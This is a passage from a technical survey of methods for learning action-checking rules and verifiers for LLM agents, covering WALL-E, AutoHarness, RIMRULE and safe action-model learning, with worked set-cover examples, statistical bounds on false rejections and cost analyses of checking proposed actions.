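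The invalid action rate also means something different for the two forms. Rules in a prompt can lower it only by changing what the model proposes, while a verifier lowers it by blocking proposals before they count as actions. With verifiers, a rate of 11.00% therefore does not measure how often the model proposed something invalid. The rate stays above zero because the verifiers do not cover every cause of failure and because the agent carries out its last proposal after five unsuccessful revisions. Adding the prompt rules removed more than half of the remaining invalid actions, so the prompt must have prevented some failures that the verifiers missed or that the model did not correct after being blocked.

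The success rates come from very few tasks. The largest difference, between rules in the prompt and verifiers, is five tasks. Even if the verifier version completed every task that the prompt version did and five more, a standard sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. The apparent harm from prompt rules is a difference of two tasks and could easily be chance. The results for invalid actions are more reliable because there are many more actions than tasks. Multiplying the averages gives about 226 invalid actions without rules, 110 with prompt rules, 89 with verifiers and 38 with both.

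The test also used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a list of rules may disrupt a newer model's planning less. The results support using verifiers to reduce wasted actions, but they can't establish that putting rules in a prompt makes an agent less successful.

### Learning the code directly

AutoHarness, from Google DeepMind, uses code instead of natural-language rules. Lou and colleagues have an LLM write two Python functions for each game. One proposes a move from the text of the board, and the other checks whether a given move is legal. The code isn't translated from a written rule, so it can't disagree with one, but a person has to read the program to find out what the check requires.

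The system improves the code by trial and error. It keeps a tree of program versions, in which each new version revises an earlier one, and rates each version by the share of its moves that were legal. It uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to revise next. It draws a random estimate of each version's quality and picks the version with the highest estimate. The estimates vary more for versions it has tested less, so it usually revises promising versions but sometimes revises one it has tested little.

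The chosen program then plays in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps. Play stops when the program makes an illegal move or crashes. The system collects up to five failed steps with their error messages, and an LLM uses them to revise the code. If the legality check approved a move that the game refused, the LLM revises both the check and the function that proposes moves. If the check correctly rejected the move, only the proposing function needs to change. Learning ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

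Lou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from an earlier generation, to learn checks for 145 games. They left out nine TextArena games in which players communicate in free text. Many of the 145 are variants, including 13 versions of the dice game Pig and nine of the number puzzle 2048. For the 32 games used in later tests, learning took an average of 14.5 revisions. Chess took 64 and Othello 62. The number depends partly on luck, since the standard version of the board game Breakthrough took two revisions and a version with a smaller board took 136.

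In new tests with ten random seeds, the learned programs made only legal moves in all 145 games. When Gemini chose the moves and the code checked them, some moves were illegal in 7 of 16 one-player games, so the summary's claim that the code prevents all illegal moves is not quite true. The lowest rate of legal moves was 96.59%, in a sliding-tile puzzle. One possible reason for the illegal moves is that during learning the code handled moves from its own proposing function, and an LLM may suggest kinds of moves that this function never produces.

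The checks still helped considerably. In the puzzle Peg Jump, the share of legal moves rose from 67.97% to 98.25%. Across 16 two-player games with 40 matches each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checks won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. In the one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone. A smaller model with a good check can therefore beat a larger model without one, at least where illegal moves are a common way to lose.

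Lou and colleagues also had the LLM write a complete player for each of the 16 one-player games, so that no LLM was needed during play. The system revised each program up to 256 times, and now rated each version by its reward as well as by whether its moves were legal. The resulting programs made no illegal moves and had an average reward of 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning. They did better than GPT-5.2 in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings cost about $640. Two-player games are harder to play this way because a good move depends on what the opponent will do.

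### What a legal-move rate leaves out

A check can achieve a perfect legal-move rate and still block many good moves. The rate is

legal moves played / (legal moves played + illegal moves played).

The formula doesn't count moves that the check blocks, because they are never played. If a chess check omitted castling, the omission wouldn't let any illegal moves through, but the player could never castle. Even a check that approved only one legal move in each position would score 100%.

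AutoHarness describes no way to correct this kind of error. Its instructions for revising the code cover illegal moves, whether the check approved or rejected them, but not legal moves that the check rejected. Those moves don't stop play or produce an error message. The search therefore pushes the code to be strict and does little to keep it from rejecting legal moves.

Lou and colleagues could have measured false rejections in some of the games. In chess, for example, they could have compared the check's verdicts with the removed list of valid moves to see which legal moves the check blocked. Where a game has no such list, a researcher can try the blocked moves in a copy of the game.

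The improved results are indirect evidence that false rejections were not a serious problem overall, since a check that blocked many good moves would probably have made the agent play worse. False rejections could still be a problem in particular games. In Bandit, where the player has to find out which option gives the highest reward, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208 when it used the check, although its share of legal moves hardly changed. Each version played only 20 matches, so the drop may be chance. The complete players are somewhat better protected against false rejections, because a program that excluded useful moves would earn a lower reward during learning.

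*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) evaluates a verifier that uses hand-written checks on 9,930 computer commands, of which 1,986 were valid. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Althoubi also warns against measuring only one kind of error, because a verifier that refuses everything is safe but useless.

Two of the checks, which test a command's syntax and whether the program exists, never flagged a valid command and caught half of the invalid ones. All 198 false alarms came from a third check, which compares a command's options with a list taken from the program's help pages. The lists were incomplete, and the verifier treated any option missing from them as invalid. WALL-E's ALFWorld code similarly treats a location without a record as empty.

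Althoubi then had the verifier withhold judgement on the most ambiguous type of option, those with a single dash and several letters. False alarms fell to 7.0%, and the verifier caught as many invalid commands as before, but only because none of the invalid commands in the benchmark contained an option of that type. In ordinary use, the verifier would let through some invalid commands that do.

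## Testing and pruning the learned rules

An LLM can misread the record when writing a rule, and can change the rule's meaning when translating it into code. WALL-E therefore ends each round of learning by using ordinary software to apply two filters to the code. The first discards every rule that contradicts a recorded outcome. The second selects a small set of the remaining rules that corrects as many of the world model's wrong predictions as possible. Wen and colleagues use the same filters, except that their second counts recorded failures instead of wrong predictions.

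### Discarding rules that block successful actions

The software runs each rule's function on the recorded transitions and compares its verdicts with what happened. For a failure rule, Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts of False, so the software discards the rule only if it rejected an action that in fact succeeded. One such case is enough, however many failures the rule explains. (Where outcomes depend partly on chance, one lucky success can remove a useful rule.)

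A rule is not penalized for accepting an action that then fails. Suppose the agent has enough planks but no table, and its attempt to craft a pickaxe fails. The rule about materials returned True, but it is kept because a failure rule only makes predictions about the actions it rejects. Another rule can catch the missing table.

When a rule's code fails the test, WALL-E deletes the rule's text too, so it can lose a correct rule that was badly translated into code. For example, the code for the Minecraft rule about weapons wrongly rejects fighting with bare hands. If the tested transitions had included a single successful bare-handed fight, WALL-E would have deleted the whole rule. The rule survived, so they presumably included no such fight.

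The test is less conclusive for the two Minecraft rules whose code queries an LLM. Even if these rules block no successful actions during the test, they may do so later because the LLM may answer differently.

### Covering the most errors with the fewest rules

Many of the surviving rules overlap. To choose among them, WALL-E collects the transitions whose outcome the LLM predicted wrongly without any rules. A rule covers one of these mispredictions if its verdict corrects it. Zhou and colleagues' objective is to

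maximise (y₁ + … + yₙ) − λ(x₁ + … + xₘ)

subject to yⱼ ≤ x₁a₁ⱼ + … + xₘaₘⱼ for every misprediction j.

Here n is the number of mispredictions, m is the number of candidate rules, and λ is a positive penalty for each rule kept. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps rule i and 0 otherwise, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if rule i covers misprediction j and 0 otherwise. The variable yⱼ is 1 if misprediction j counts as covered, which the constraint allows only when at least one kept rule covers it. Each misprediction counts at most once, even if several kept rules cover it.

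Zhou and colleagues set λ "very small", but any value below 1 gives the same result, because each newly covered misprediction adds 1 to the total and an extra rule subtracts only λ. The best set therefore covers every misprediction that the candidates can cover, using as few rules as possible. WALL-E's setting removes duplicates but not rules that rest on a single case. With λ at 2.5, a rule would need to cover at least three new cases to be included.

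A failure rule that returns False corrects the LLM's prediction if the LLM expected success and the action failed. If the LLM expected failure and the action succeeded, returning False would also be wrong, and the first filter would already have discarded the rule. The selected rules can therefore only make the world model more cautious.

The selection also depends on the LLM, because WALL-E drops a correct rule if it covers only failures that the LLM already predicts. This does little harm inside WALL-E, where the LLM makes the first prediction and the code only overrides it, but another LLM might miss those failures without the rule. Wen and colleagues' agent has no world model to fall back on, so it makes sense for their system to count all recorded failures.

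### The greedy algorithm on six failures

Both systems choose rules with a greedy algorithm. At each step, it adds the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered. Suppose there are six recorded failures, all of which the LLM mispredicted, and five candidate rules:

- R1 covers failures 1, 2 and 3.
- R2 covers failures 3 and 4.
- R3 covers failures 4 and 5.
- R4 covers failures 1 and 2.
- R5 covers all six failures but also blocks one action that succeeded.

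The first filter discards R5. The table gives the number of new failures that each remaining rule would cover in each round.

| Round | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | keep R1 |
| 2 | already kept | 1 | 2 | 0 | keep R3 |
| 3 | already kept | 0 | already kept | 0 | stop |

The algorithm keeps R1 and R3, which leaves failure 6 uncovered and gives an objective value of 5 − 2λ. R5 alone would have scored higher, at 6 − λ, because the objective has no penalty for blocking successes. The software therefore has to apply the first filter before the second.

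R5 may have been nearly right, but neither filter repairs rules, so an LLM would have to propose a narrower version in a later round. Until then, the agent can repeat failure 6.

R2 may also describe a genuine precondition, such as needing a table to craft. If the agent lacked a table in failures 3 and 4 but also broke R1 or R3 each time, R2 catches no additional failures, so the algorithm drops it. If the agent later tries to craft when only the table is missing, the action will pass the check and fail.

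### What the greedy method guarantees

Without a limit on the number of rules, the greedy method covers every case that the candidates can cover, because it stops only when no rule adds anything, though it may use more rules than necessary. WALL-E 2.0 replaces the penalty λ with a limit *l* on the number of rules, which can make the method miss the best coverage. Suppose rule A covers cases 1 to 4, B covers 1, 2 and 5, and C covers 3, 4 and 6. With a limit of two, the greedy method takes A first and then either B or C, covering five cases, while B and C together cover all six.

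The shortfall has a known limit. Let OPT be the largest number of cases that any *l* rules can cover. If the greedy method has covered c cases so far, the *l* best rules together cover at least OPT − c of the others. At least one of those rules must then cover at least (OPT − c)/*l* new cases, and the greedy method picks a rule at least that good. Each step therefore closes at least 1/*l* of the remaining gap, and after *l* steps

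coverage ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/*l*)ˡ] × OPT.

The guarantee is 100% for one rule, 75% for two, about 70% for three and 67% for five, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. It applies only to the recorded cases, not to new ones.

Fifteen candidate rules have only 32,768 possible subsets, so a program can check them all without the approximation.

### Learning rules without pruning them

Zhou and colleagues tested the pruning stage of WALL-E 2.0 in Mars, the survival game with altered rules. The reward is mainly the number of achievements the agent unlocks, minus a small penalty for lost health. The score gives more weight to rare achievements.

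| Version of the agent | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No rules and no world model | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| Learned rules without pruning | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| Limit of one rule | 4.3 | 8.1% |
| Limit of three rules | 5.7 | 9.5% |
| Limit of five rules | 6.2 | 12.8% |
| No limit (six rules selected) | 6.7 | 15.3% |

With unpruned rules, the agent earned less than half the reward of an agent with no rules. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noisy or conflicting rules. The loss is more likely to have come from rules that blocked useful actions than from redundant rules, since a rule that rejects only actions another rule already rejects does not change any verdict. A single bad rule is enough to block useful actions.

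The comparison with the agent without rules is not exact. That agent's two figures match the same paper's averages for Reflexion, an earlier agent that writes comments on its own failed attempts, so it may differ from the agent with rules in more than the rules. But an agent with a rule-free world model earned 3.8, also far above 1.5.

The experiment does not measure the two filters separately. Zhou and colleagues describe only the coverage step of this pruning stage, and that step alone would have chosen R5 in the example above. But they say the stage removes conflicting rules, so WALL-E 2.0 may still apply the first filter as WALL-E did.

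The results also give no reason to limit the number of rules, since every tighter limit lowered the reward. The smaller differences are uncertain, however, because the ablation results do not include a measure of spread. In the main Mars experiment, WALL-E 2.0 made nine attempts in each of eight kinds of world. If the ± values there are standard deviations between attempts, the average of 6.7 has a standard error of about 0.3. With a similar error in the ablation, chance could easily explain the half-point difference between five rules and six, but not the five-point difference between pruning and no pruning.

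Coverage also only approximates usefulness, because the algorithm weights every misprediction equally. A mistake about placing a table can delay all later crafting, while another mistake may waste only one step.

### How many rules survive

Wen and colleagues report how many rules were left after each filter.

| Environment | Candidate rules | No false rejections in the record | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
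| ALFWorld | 17 | 15 | 6 |
| WebShop | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| TextCraft | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The first filter removed two of the 32 candidates, and the second removed 19 of the remaining 30 because they added no coverage. Some of the 30 rules that passed the first filter may still be false, because the LLM wrote them to fit the same successful and failed transitions that the software then used to test them, and such rules will usually pass.

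The selected rules are easy to understand. In ALFWorld, they mainly check what the agent is holding and where it is before it puts down, opens or takes something. The three TextCraft rules check that the requested quantity matches a valid recipe and that the agent has enough of the ingredients.

Wen and colleagues describe the stopping point in two ways. In the main text, the algorithm stops at a preset number of rules or when the gain from another rule falls below a threshold, but in the appendix it continues until no rule adds any coverage. The difference matters because a threshold could exclude rules that cover a single failure.

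### What zero false rejections proves

A rule that blocked no successful action in the record may still block some in future. Let p be the share of successful actions of the relevant type that the rule would block. If the record contains n independent successes of that type, the probability that the rule blocks none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Unless n is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 40 successes, it is about 3/40, or 7.5%. A rule that blocked none of 40 successful crafts could therefore still block about one good craft in 13.

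Only successful actions of the type a rule covers count towards n, because the rule's function returns True for every other type. A thousand successful moves between rooms, for example, do not test a rule about cleaning. Wen and colleagues' ALFWorld record has 644 successes, which would give a bound of about 0.5% if they all tested the same rule. But only one of ALFWorld's six task types involves cleaning. If eight of the 50 training tasks each contributed one successful cleaning action, the bound for a cleaning rule would be 31%.

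The successes must also be independent. Ten crafts in one game, with nearly the same inventory and surroundings, are weaker evidence than ten crafts in different games. The bound applies only to situations like those in the record, and an agent may meet different ones in new tasks.

Choosing among many candidates weakens the evidence further. A rule that blocks 7.5% of good actions has about a 4% chance of passing 40 tests. If 17 rules were all this bad and passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one would pass is about 54%. For a bound that holds for all m candidates at once, 3/n becomes roughly

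(3 + ln m)/n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 17 candidates and 40 successes, this is about 15%.

Even that figure is too favourable, because it is valid only if the 17 rules were fixed before anyone looked at the data. An LLM that reads the record first can reject any number of rules that the record contradicts without writing them down. If it in effect chose from a million possible rules, the bound would be 42%. A simple remedy is to write the rules from one part of the record and test them on another, so that m is just the number of rules tested.

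A rule that blocks few good actions overall can still be wrong when it applies. Suppose the record contains 40 successful crafts, all in daylight, and one failed craft at night. The rule "crafting fails at night" blocks none of the successes and covers the failure, so it can pass both filters. If the agent rarely crafts at night, the rule may block few good crafts overall, but it would still block every good craft attempted at night.

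The answer to this second question depends on how often the rule's condition was true in the record. If it was true k times and the action failed each time, the 95% upper bound on the rule's error rate when it applies is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is 63% for k = 3 and 95% for k = 1. Under WALL-E's objective, one newly covered case is enough to keep a rule, so the record may contain almost no statistical support for it. Any confidence in such a rule has to come from the LLM's general knowledge, or from the environment's feedback if it includes the cause of the failure.

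### Allowing only what has worked before

WALL-E's test lets the agent do anything that no rule forbids. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) takes the opposite approach, now called safe action-model learning. It is meant for settings where a failed action has severe consequences or where the agent cannot make a new plan after a failure, such as a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient's body.

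Their method uses only successful trajectories, which might come from a human operator. For each action, it lists the facts that were true every time the action succeeded, and treats all of them as preconditions. If s₁, …, sₙ are the sets of facts that were true before each success, and pre(a) is the set of true preconditions of action a, then

pre(a) ⊆ s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ … ∩ sₙ.

A real precondition must have been true every time the action succeeded, so it has to be in the intersection. If the agent acts only when every fact in the intersection is true, all the real preconditions are true and the action can't fail. Stern and Juba treat the effects of actions in a similar way and prove that any plan made with the learned model will work in the real environment. They assume that the agent can observe the full state and that outcomes are deterministic.

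At first, the learned rules reject many valid actions. Stern and Juba illustrate this with a truck that drives from A to B, picks up a package, drives to C and unloads it. After this one example, the model allows the truck to drive from A to B only if the package is at B, because the package was there the only time the truck made that trip. A second trajectory in which the truck makes the same trip with the package elsewhere removes the false precondition.

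In both methods, a success can therefore loosen the restrictions, by eliminating an overly strict rule in WALL-E or a supposed precondition in safe learning. But safe learning starts with every restriction that can be expressed using the recorded state, while WALL-E starts with the few that an LLM has generated. If the LLM doesn't generate a rule for a real precondition, WALL-E won't check it, whereas safe learning includes that precondition from the start as long as it is part of the recorded state.

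A model can agree with past successes and still be unsafe. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) gives the extreme case of a model with correct effects and no preconditions. Such a model is consistent with every successful trajectory, yet it allows any action in any state. Similarly, an empty list of failure rules would pass WALL-E's first filter.

Stern and Juba also calculate how many trajectories are enough for the safe method to become useful. The number is

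(2 ln d)|A|/ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)).

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of state variables, and d is the largest number of values a variable can have. With this many trajectories, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the learned model will be good enough to solve a new solvable task with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof adds up the chances of error over all possible sets of preconditions, as the calculation for m candidates did above.

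The number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to the number of variables and only slightly faster than the number of actions, but it can be large even for a tiny problem. The truck example has two variables with at most four values each, and 12 actions, counting only moves between different places. For a 90% chance of solving a new task (ε = 0.1) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives about 3,600 trajectories. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer may be enough in practice. Still, a Minecraft agent with dozens of inventory counts in its state would rarely be in a state where every recorded detail matched its past successes.

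*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) presents the cautious and permissive approaches as two ends of one range. Its method finds all the action models consistent with the data. The pessimistic model allows only actions that are certain to work, while the optimistic model allows any that might. If the task can be solved in the real environment, the optimistic model also has a plan for it, but its plans can fail in practice. Failed actions help narrow the optimistic model.

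Suppose the agent has mined successfully only in daylight with an iron pickaxe, and has failed once, at night without the pickaxe. The preconditions could be the pickaxe, daylight or both. Mining is certain to work with the pickaxe in daylight and certain to fail without it at night, but the other two combinations are undecided. The pessimistic model blocks both and the optimistic model allows both. An LLM that knows about mining would write a rule requiring the pickaxe, which blocks mining without it in daylight and allows mining with it at night. The rule settles both cases before the agent has tried either, but it is right only if the LLM's knowledge fits the environment.

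### Choosing rules by description length

*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different criterion to decide which rules to keep. Its agent answers questions by calling software tools, and its rules are advice in the prompt rather than checks on single actions. In one example, the agent queries a genealogy tool directly for a man's maternal grandfather, and the tool finds no data. The resulting rule is to look up the intermediate relatives first, starting with the mother.

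An LLM writes each candidate rule by comparing a failed attempt with a correct solution to the same question. The system keeps the rule only if adding it to the prompt improves the agent's performance on that question. It then translates the rules into a short symbolic form with fixed fields, such as topic and recommended action, so that wording does not affect their length.

The selection uses the principle of minimum description length, by which the best explanation is the one that allows the shortest combined description of the explanation and the data. For a set of rules H and a set of failures D, Gao and colleagues minimise

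MDL(H) = L(H) + L(D | H).

The first term is the cost of the rules, L(H) = α Σ ℓ(r), where ℓ(r) is the length of rule r in symbols and α sets the price per symbol. The second term is the cost of describing which failures the rules correct:

L(D | H) = −[k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)],

where n is the number of failures and k is the number that the agent gets right with the rules in its prompt. Starting with all the candidates, the system repeatedly deletes a rule or extends it from one tool to a whole category of tools, as long as the change lowers the total.

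Unlike WALL-E's objective with a small λ, this one can drop a rule that corrects only one failure. If the rules correct 90 of 100 failures, deleting a ten-symbol rule needed to correct one of them raises the second term from 32.5 to 34.7, but it lowers the total whenever α is above about 0.21.

However, the second term is zero both when the rules correct every failure and when they correct none, and it is highest when they correct half. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing would minimise the term, but argue that this never happens in practice because the search starts from a set of rules that performs well. The argument holds only if the starting set corrects more than half of the failures. If it corrects 30 out of 100, losing one correction lowers the term from 61.1 to 60.2, so the objective rewards deleting a useful rule.

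The starting set may not always have been above half. The training set from ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that need several tool calls, had 392 questions. If Llama 3.2, a small model, failed on them as often as on similar test questions, it had about 290 failures, and these produced only 72 candidate rules. Gao and colleagues choose α by the agent's accuracy on the failures after pruning, which gives some protection, but counting the uncorrected failures directly, as a coverage objective does, would avoid the problem.

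The objective also does not account for rules that make the agent fail questions it previously answered correctly, because D contains only failures. RIMRULE therefore has no equivalent of the filter that removes rules with false rejections.

Even so, pruning improved accuracy in all four tests with Llama 3.2. The second benchmark, BFCL, tests whether a model calls the right functions. "Unseen" questions involve tools that did not appear in training.

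| Stage | ToolHop rules | ToolHop accuracy | ToolHop unseen | BFCL rules | BFCL accuracy | BFCL unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 26.5% | 35.1% | 0 | 50.1% | 45.0% |
| All candidates | 72 | 27.6% | 42.1% | 151 | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| After pruning | 67 | 31.1% | 43.1% | 121 | 56.6% | 48.5% |

Pruning raises accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points, but each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.0 to 1.6 points. The test sets are also small. The largest gain was measured on 70 questions, so it amounts to between two and three questions. RIMRULE's unpruned rules still helped, unlike those in Mars. One likely reason is that RIMRULE puts only the rules most relevant to a question in the prompt, and the model can ignore bad advice, whereas it can't override a verifier that wrongly blocks an action.

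Gao and colleagues also had an LLM merge the rules by reading them, without measuring their effect on the failures. Accuracy with the merged rules was 27.5% on ToolHop and 52.1% on BFCL, and the BFCL result was worse than with the original unpruned list. This favours selecting rules by their measured effects, as WALL-E's filters also do, over having an LLM judge their text.

The selected rules also helped other models. Rules learned from Llama 3.2's failures raised accuracy on BFCL by 4.0 points for GPT-4o, 1.7 for Llama 4 and 2.0 for o1-mini. On ToolHop, Llama 4 gained 2.9 points and o1-mini 4.2, while GPT-4o lost 0.7, which is within the margin of error. Rules learned from GPT-4o's own failures raised its ToolHop accuracy by 2.2 points.

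## Checking an action before it is executed

The rules that survive pruning take effect when the agent is about to act. In outline, WALL-E 2.0 goes through this loop before each action:

```
repeat
    the agent proposes an action
    the world model predicts success or failure
    an active rule overrides the prediction if the two disagree
    if the final prediction is success, leave the loop
until the agent reaches its limit on proposals
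execute the latest proposal
```

Suppose the agent is playing Mars and has two saplings, two wooden pickaxes and a wooden sword, as in a sample state from Zhou and colleagues. It proposes mining iron, and the world model wrongly predicts success. One learned rule is that mining iron fails without a stone pickaxe or better. The rule's code searches the inventory for a stone, iron or diamond pickaxe, finds none and returns False, which changes the final prediction to failure. The agent receives the explanation "You need a stone_pickaxe or better to mine iron" and a suggestion to craft or acquire one. It might then propose mining stone, which requires only a wooden pickaxe. That proposal would pass, and the agent would execute it.

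A specific suggestion makes the next proposal more likely to work. The corresponding code in the first WALL-E suggests only "an appropriate tool", which is little help to an agent that wrongly chose a wooden pickaxe. The WALL-E 2.0 rule names both the ore and the tool, although the prompt for writing rules still forbids naming specific items. This makes the message more useful, but the rule doesn't cover mining a diamond with the wrong pickaxe.

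### When a rule is active

A failure rule is *active* when it returns False. (A rule for recognising successes would be active when it returned True.) The iron rule is inactive if the agent has a stone pickaxe or proposes any action other than mining iron.

Failure rules can only change a predicted success to a failure, so they cannot correct an LLM that wrongly predicts failure, and the agent may abandon a workable plan even though every rule is correct. The agent also gets less help in that case, because the explanations and suggestions come from violated rules. An advantage of using only failure rules is that active rules cannot contradict each other about the outcome, as a failure rule and a success rule could.

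### Planning several steps ahead

An agent that checks only its next action may walk all the way to the iron before finding out that it needs a better pickaxe. The first WALL-E addresses this with *model-predictive control*, a method from engineering. A controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan, and then plans again from the state it has actually reached. Zhou and colleagues write the objective as choosing the actions a(t), …, a(t+H) that maximise

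E[F(ŝ(t+1)) + γF(ŝ(t+2)) + … + γᴴF(ŝ(t+H+1))].

Here ŝ is a predicted state, F is the reward for reaching it, and E is the average over uncertain outcomes. H sets how far ahead the agent looks, and the discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

In Minecraft, the reward is 1 if the world model predicts that a step will succeed and 0 if it predicts failure. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a plan to mine stone, craft a stone pickaxe and mine iron scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 if all three steps are predicted to succeed, and 1.9 if only the last is predicted to fail. Mining stone three times can also score 2.71, because the reward measures only whether steps are feasible. Progress towards the goal therefore depends on the LLM that writes the plan.

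This reward also makes an extensive search unnecessary. Conventional model-predictive control often compares many randomly chosen action sequences. In WALL-E, an LLM writes one plan and the world model checks it step by step. When the world model predicts a failure, the LLM revises the plan from the state just before that step. Once every step passes, the plan has the highest possible reward for its length.

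When an agent plans several steps ahead, the rules have to check later actions against predicted states, which may be wrong. In the example, the check on mining iron uses the inventory that the LLM predicts the agent will have after crafting. The check rejects a good plan if the LLM leaves out the new stone pickaxe, and accepts a bad one if the LLM includes a pickaxe that the agent won't be able to craft. The learned rules correct predictions of whether an action will succeed, but not these errors in the predicted state. If each step's details are right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the predicted state after ten steps is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Planning again from the actual state limits how far these errors accumulate.

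In ALFWorld, Zhou and colleagues set H to 0, so the agent looks only one step ahead and checks only whether the next action should succeed. They did this because ALFWorld tasks require the agent to keep gathering information. For example, before the agent opens a drawer, it doesn't know whether the mug is inside, so the world model would have to invent the drawer's contents to judge whether taking the mug will work.

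The published algorithm for WALL-E 2.0 also checks one action at a time, and its world model predicts only whether the action will succeed or fail. Zhou and colleagues argue that most of the next state follows from that prediction. For example, successfully making a table adds a table and uses up materials. Predicting the whole state would add noise from things like weather and nearby creatures.

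### When no proposal passes

Without a limit on revisions, an agent that kept proposing rejected actions would never act. In the Minecraft tests of the first WALL-E, a task counted as failed if the agent used up its replanning rounds or ten minutes. When WALL-E 2.0 reaches its limit, it instead executes its latest proposal, and the agent from Wen and colleagues does the same after five revisions. In both systems, an action that fails the check can therefore still be executed.

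In their pseudocode, the agent doesn't check the final revision, but this changes nothing because it would execute the action whatever the verdict. Read literally, the loop also allows six revisions, not five.

This fallback is reasonable where a failed action does little harm. If a rule wrongly blocks an action, executing the action anyway lets the agent continue, and its success is evidence against the rule. If the rule is right, the action fails and an agent in ALFWorld loses only one step.

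A revised action helps only if it differs from the rejected one. Wen and colleagues run their models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt would tend to produce the same action again. The explanation therefore has to include information that changes the model's choice.

### How many failures get through

A simple calculation shows what a check can achieve. Suppose a share q of the agent's proposals are bad. The check catches a share r of the bad proposals and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones. The proposals that pass are then made up of

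- bad proposals that the check misses: q(1 − r)
- good proposals that the check accepts: (1 − q)(1 − f).

If the agent keeps proposing until something passes, and each proposal is independent of the earlier ones, the share of executed actions that fail is

q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

With q = 0.20, r = 0.80 and f = 0, this is 0.04 / 0.84, or 4.8%. The average number of proposals per executed action is 1 divided by the same denominator. In the table, q stays at 0.20 and the quality of the check varies.

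| Bad proposals caught (r) | Good proposals rejected (f) | Executed actions that fail | Proposals per executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0% | 4.8% | 1.19 |
| 80% | 50% | 9.1% | 2.27 |
| 95.8% | 10% | 1.2% | 1.37 |

The last row uses the error rates that Althoubi measured for hand-written checks on computer commands. False rejections raise the share of failures among the actions that pass, because they remove good actions. They also make the agent propose more actions.

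Under these assumptions, limiting the number of revisions matters very little. With r = 0.80 and f = 0, allowing one revision and then executing the revised action whatever the check's result gives a failure rate of 7.2%. Allowing five revisions lowers the rate to 4.8%, the same as with no limit.

Real proposals are not independent, since an agent that has misunderstood its situation is likely to repeat the same kind of mistake. Results from Wen and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. In ALFWorld, their verifiers reduced the invalid action rate from 26.33% to 11.81% for an agent that was also given guidance about the stages of its task. If we take the first figure as q and assume no false rejections, the formula gives r = 63%. For an agent without the guidance, the rate fell only from 16.73% to 12.98%, which gives r = 26% under the same assumptions.

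The learned rules were the same for both agents. The agents may have made different mistakes, or one may have run out of revisions more often. Either way, r depends on the agent as well as the check, so a value measured with one agent may not hold for another.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of checking one proposal, L the loss from executing a bad action, and B the cost of blocking a good one. Leaving aside limits on revisions, a check is worthwhile if

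qrL > C + (1 − q)fB.

If 20% of proposed actions are bad (q = 0.20) and the check catches 80% of them (r = 0.80) without blocking any good ones (f = 0), checking is worthwhile only if the loss from a failed action is more than 6.25 times the loss from running a check. If only 2% of a stronger model's proposals are bad, the loss from a failed action must be more than 62.5 times as large. False rejections also matter more when bad proposals are this rare. If the check blocks 10% of good actions (f = 0.10), it blocks about six good actions for every bad one, so it can be worthwhile only if a failed action does more than six times as much harm as a blocked good one.

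Checking inventory counts with code takes almost no compute, but checking with a world model takes an LLM call for every proposed action, including the good ones. In the first WALL-E's Minecraft tests, adding a world model increased text token use on the easy wood and stone tasks but reduced it on the harder ones. If the environment rejects bad actions with no other effect, as ALFWorld does, trying an action may be the most efficient way to check it.

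For irreversible actions, L can be very large. If each action independently has a 4.8% chance of failure, a task of 20 actions has a 62% chance of at least one failure. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a check that catches about 99.8% of bad proposals. The usual fallback also becomes dangerous, since it executes an action that the check may have rejected. It would be safer for the agent to stop or ask a person, even though the rejection might be mistaken. Learning from failures also becomes too harmful, and Stern and Juba designed their method for this case.

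A precondition check may not apply to an irreversible action. In WebShop, clicking "Buy Now" ends the task, but both rules that Wen and colleagues kept would let an agent buy the wrong product.

### Rules that also guide the agent

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) extended learned rules to actions that are feasible but wasteful. One LLM, the *actor*, chooses each action. Another, the *critic*, reads completed trajectories and writes rules about what the actor should do differently. A program checks each new action against the rules. If the action breaks a rule, the actor receives that rule and has to choose again.

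The rules use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Every rule has the form

G(condition ⇒ X(action)),

where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The learned rule for iron, in words, is

G(no stone or iron pickaxe equipped ⇒ X(do not mine iron ore)).

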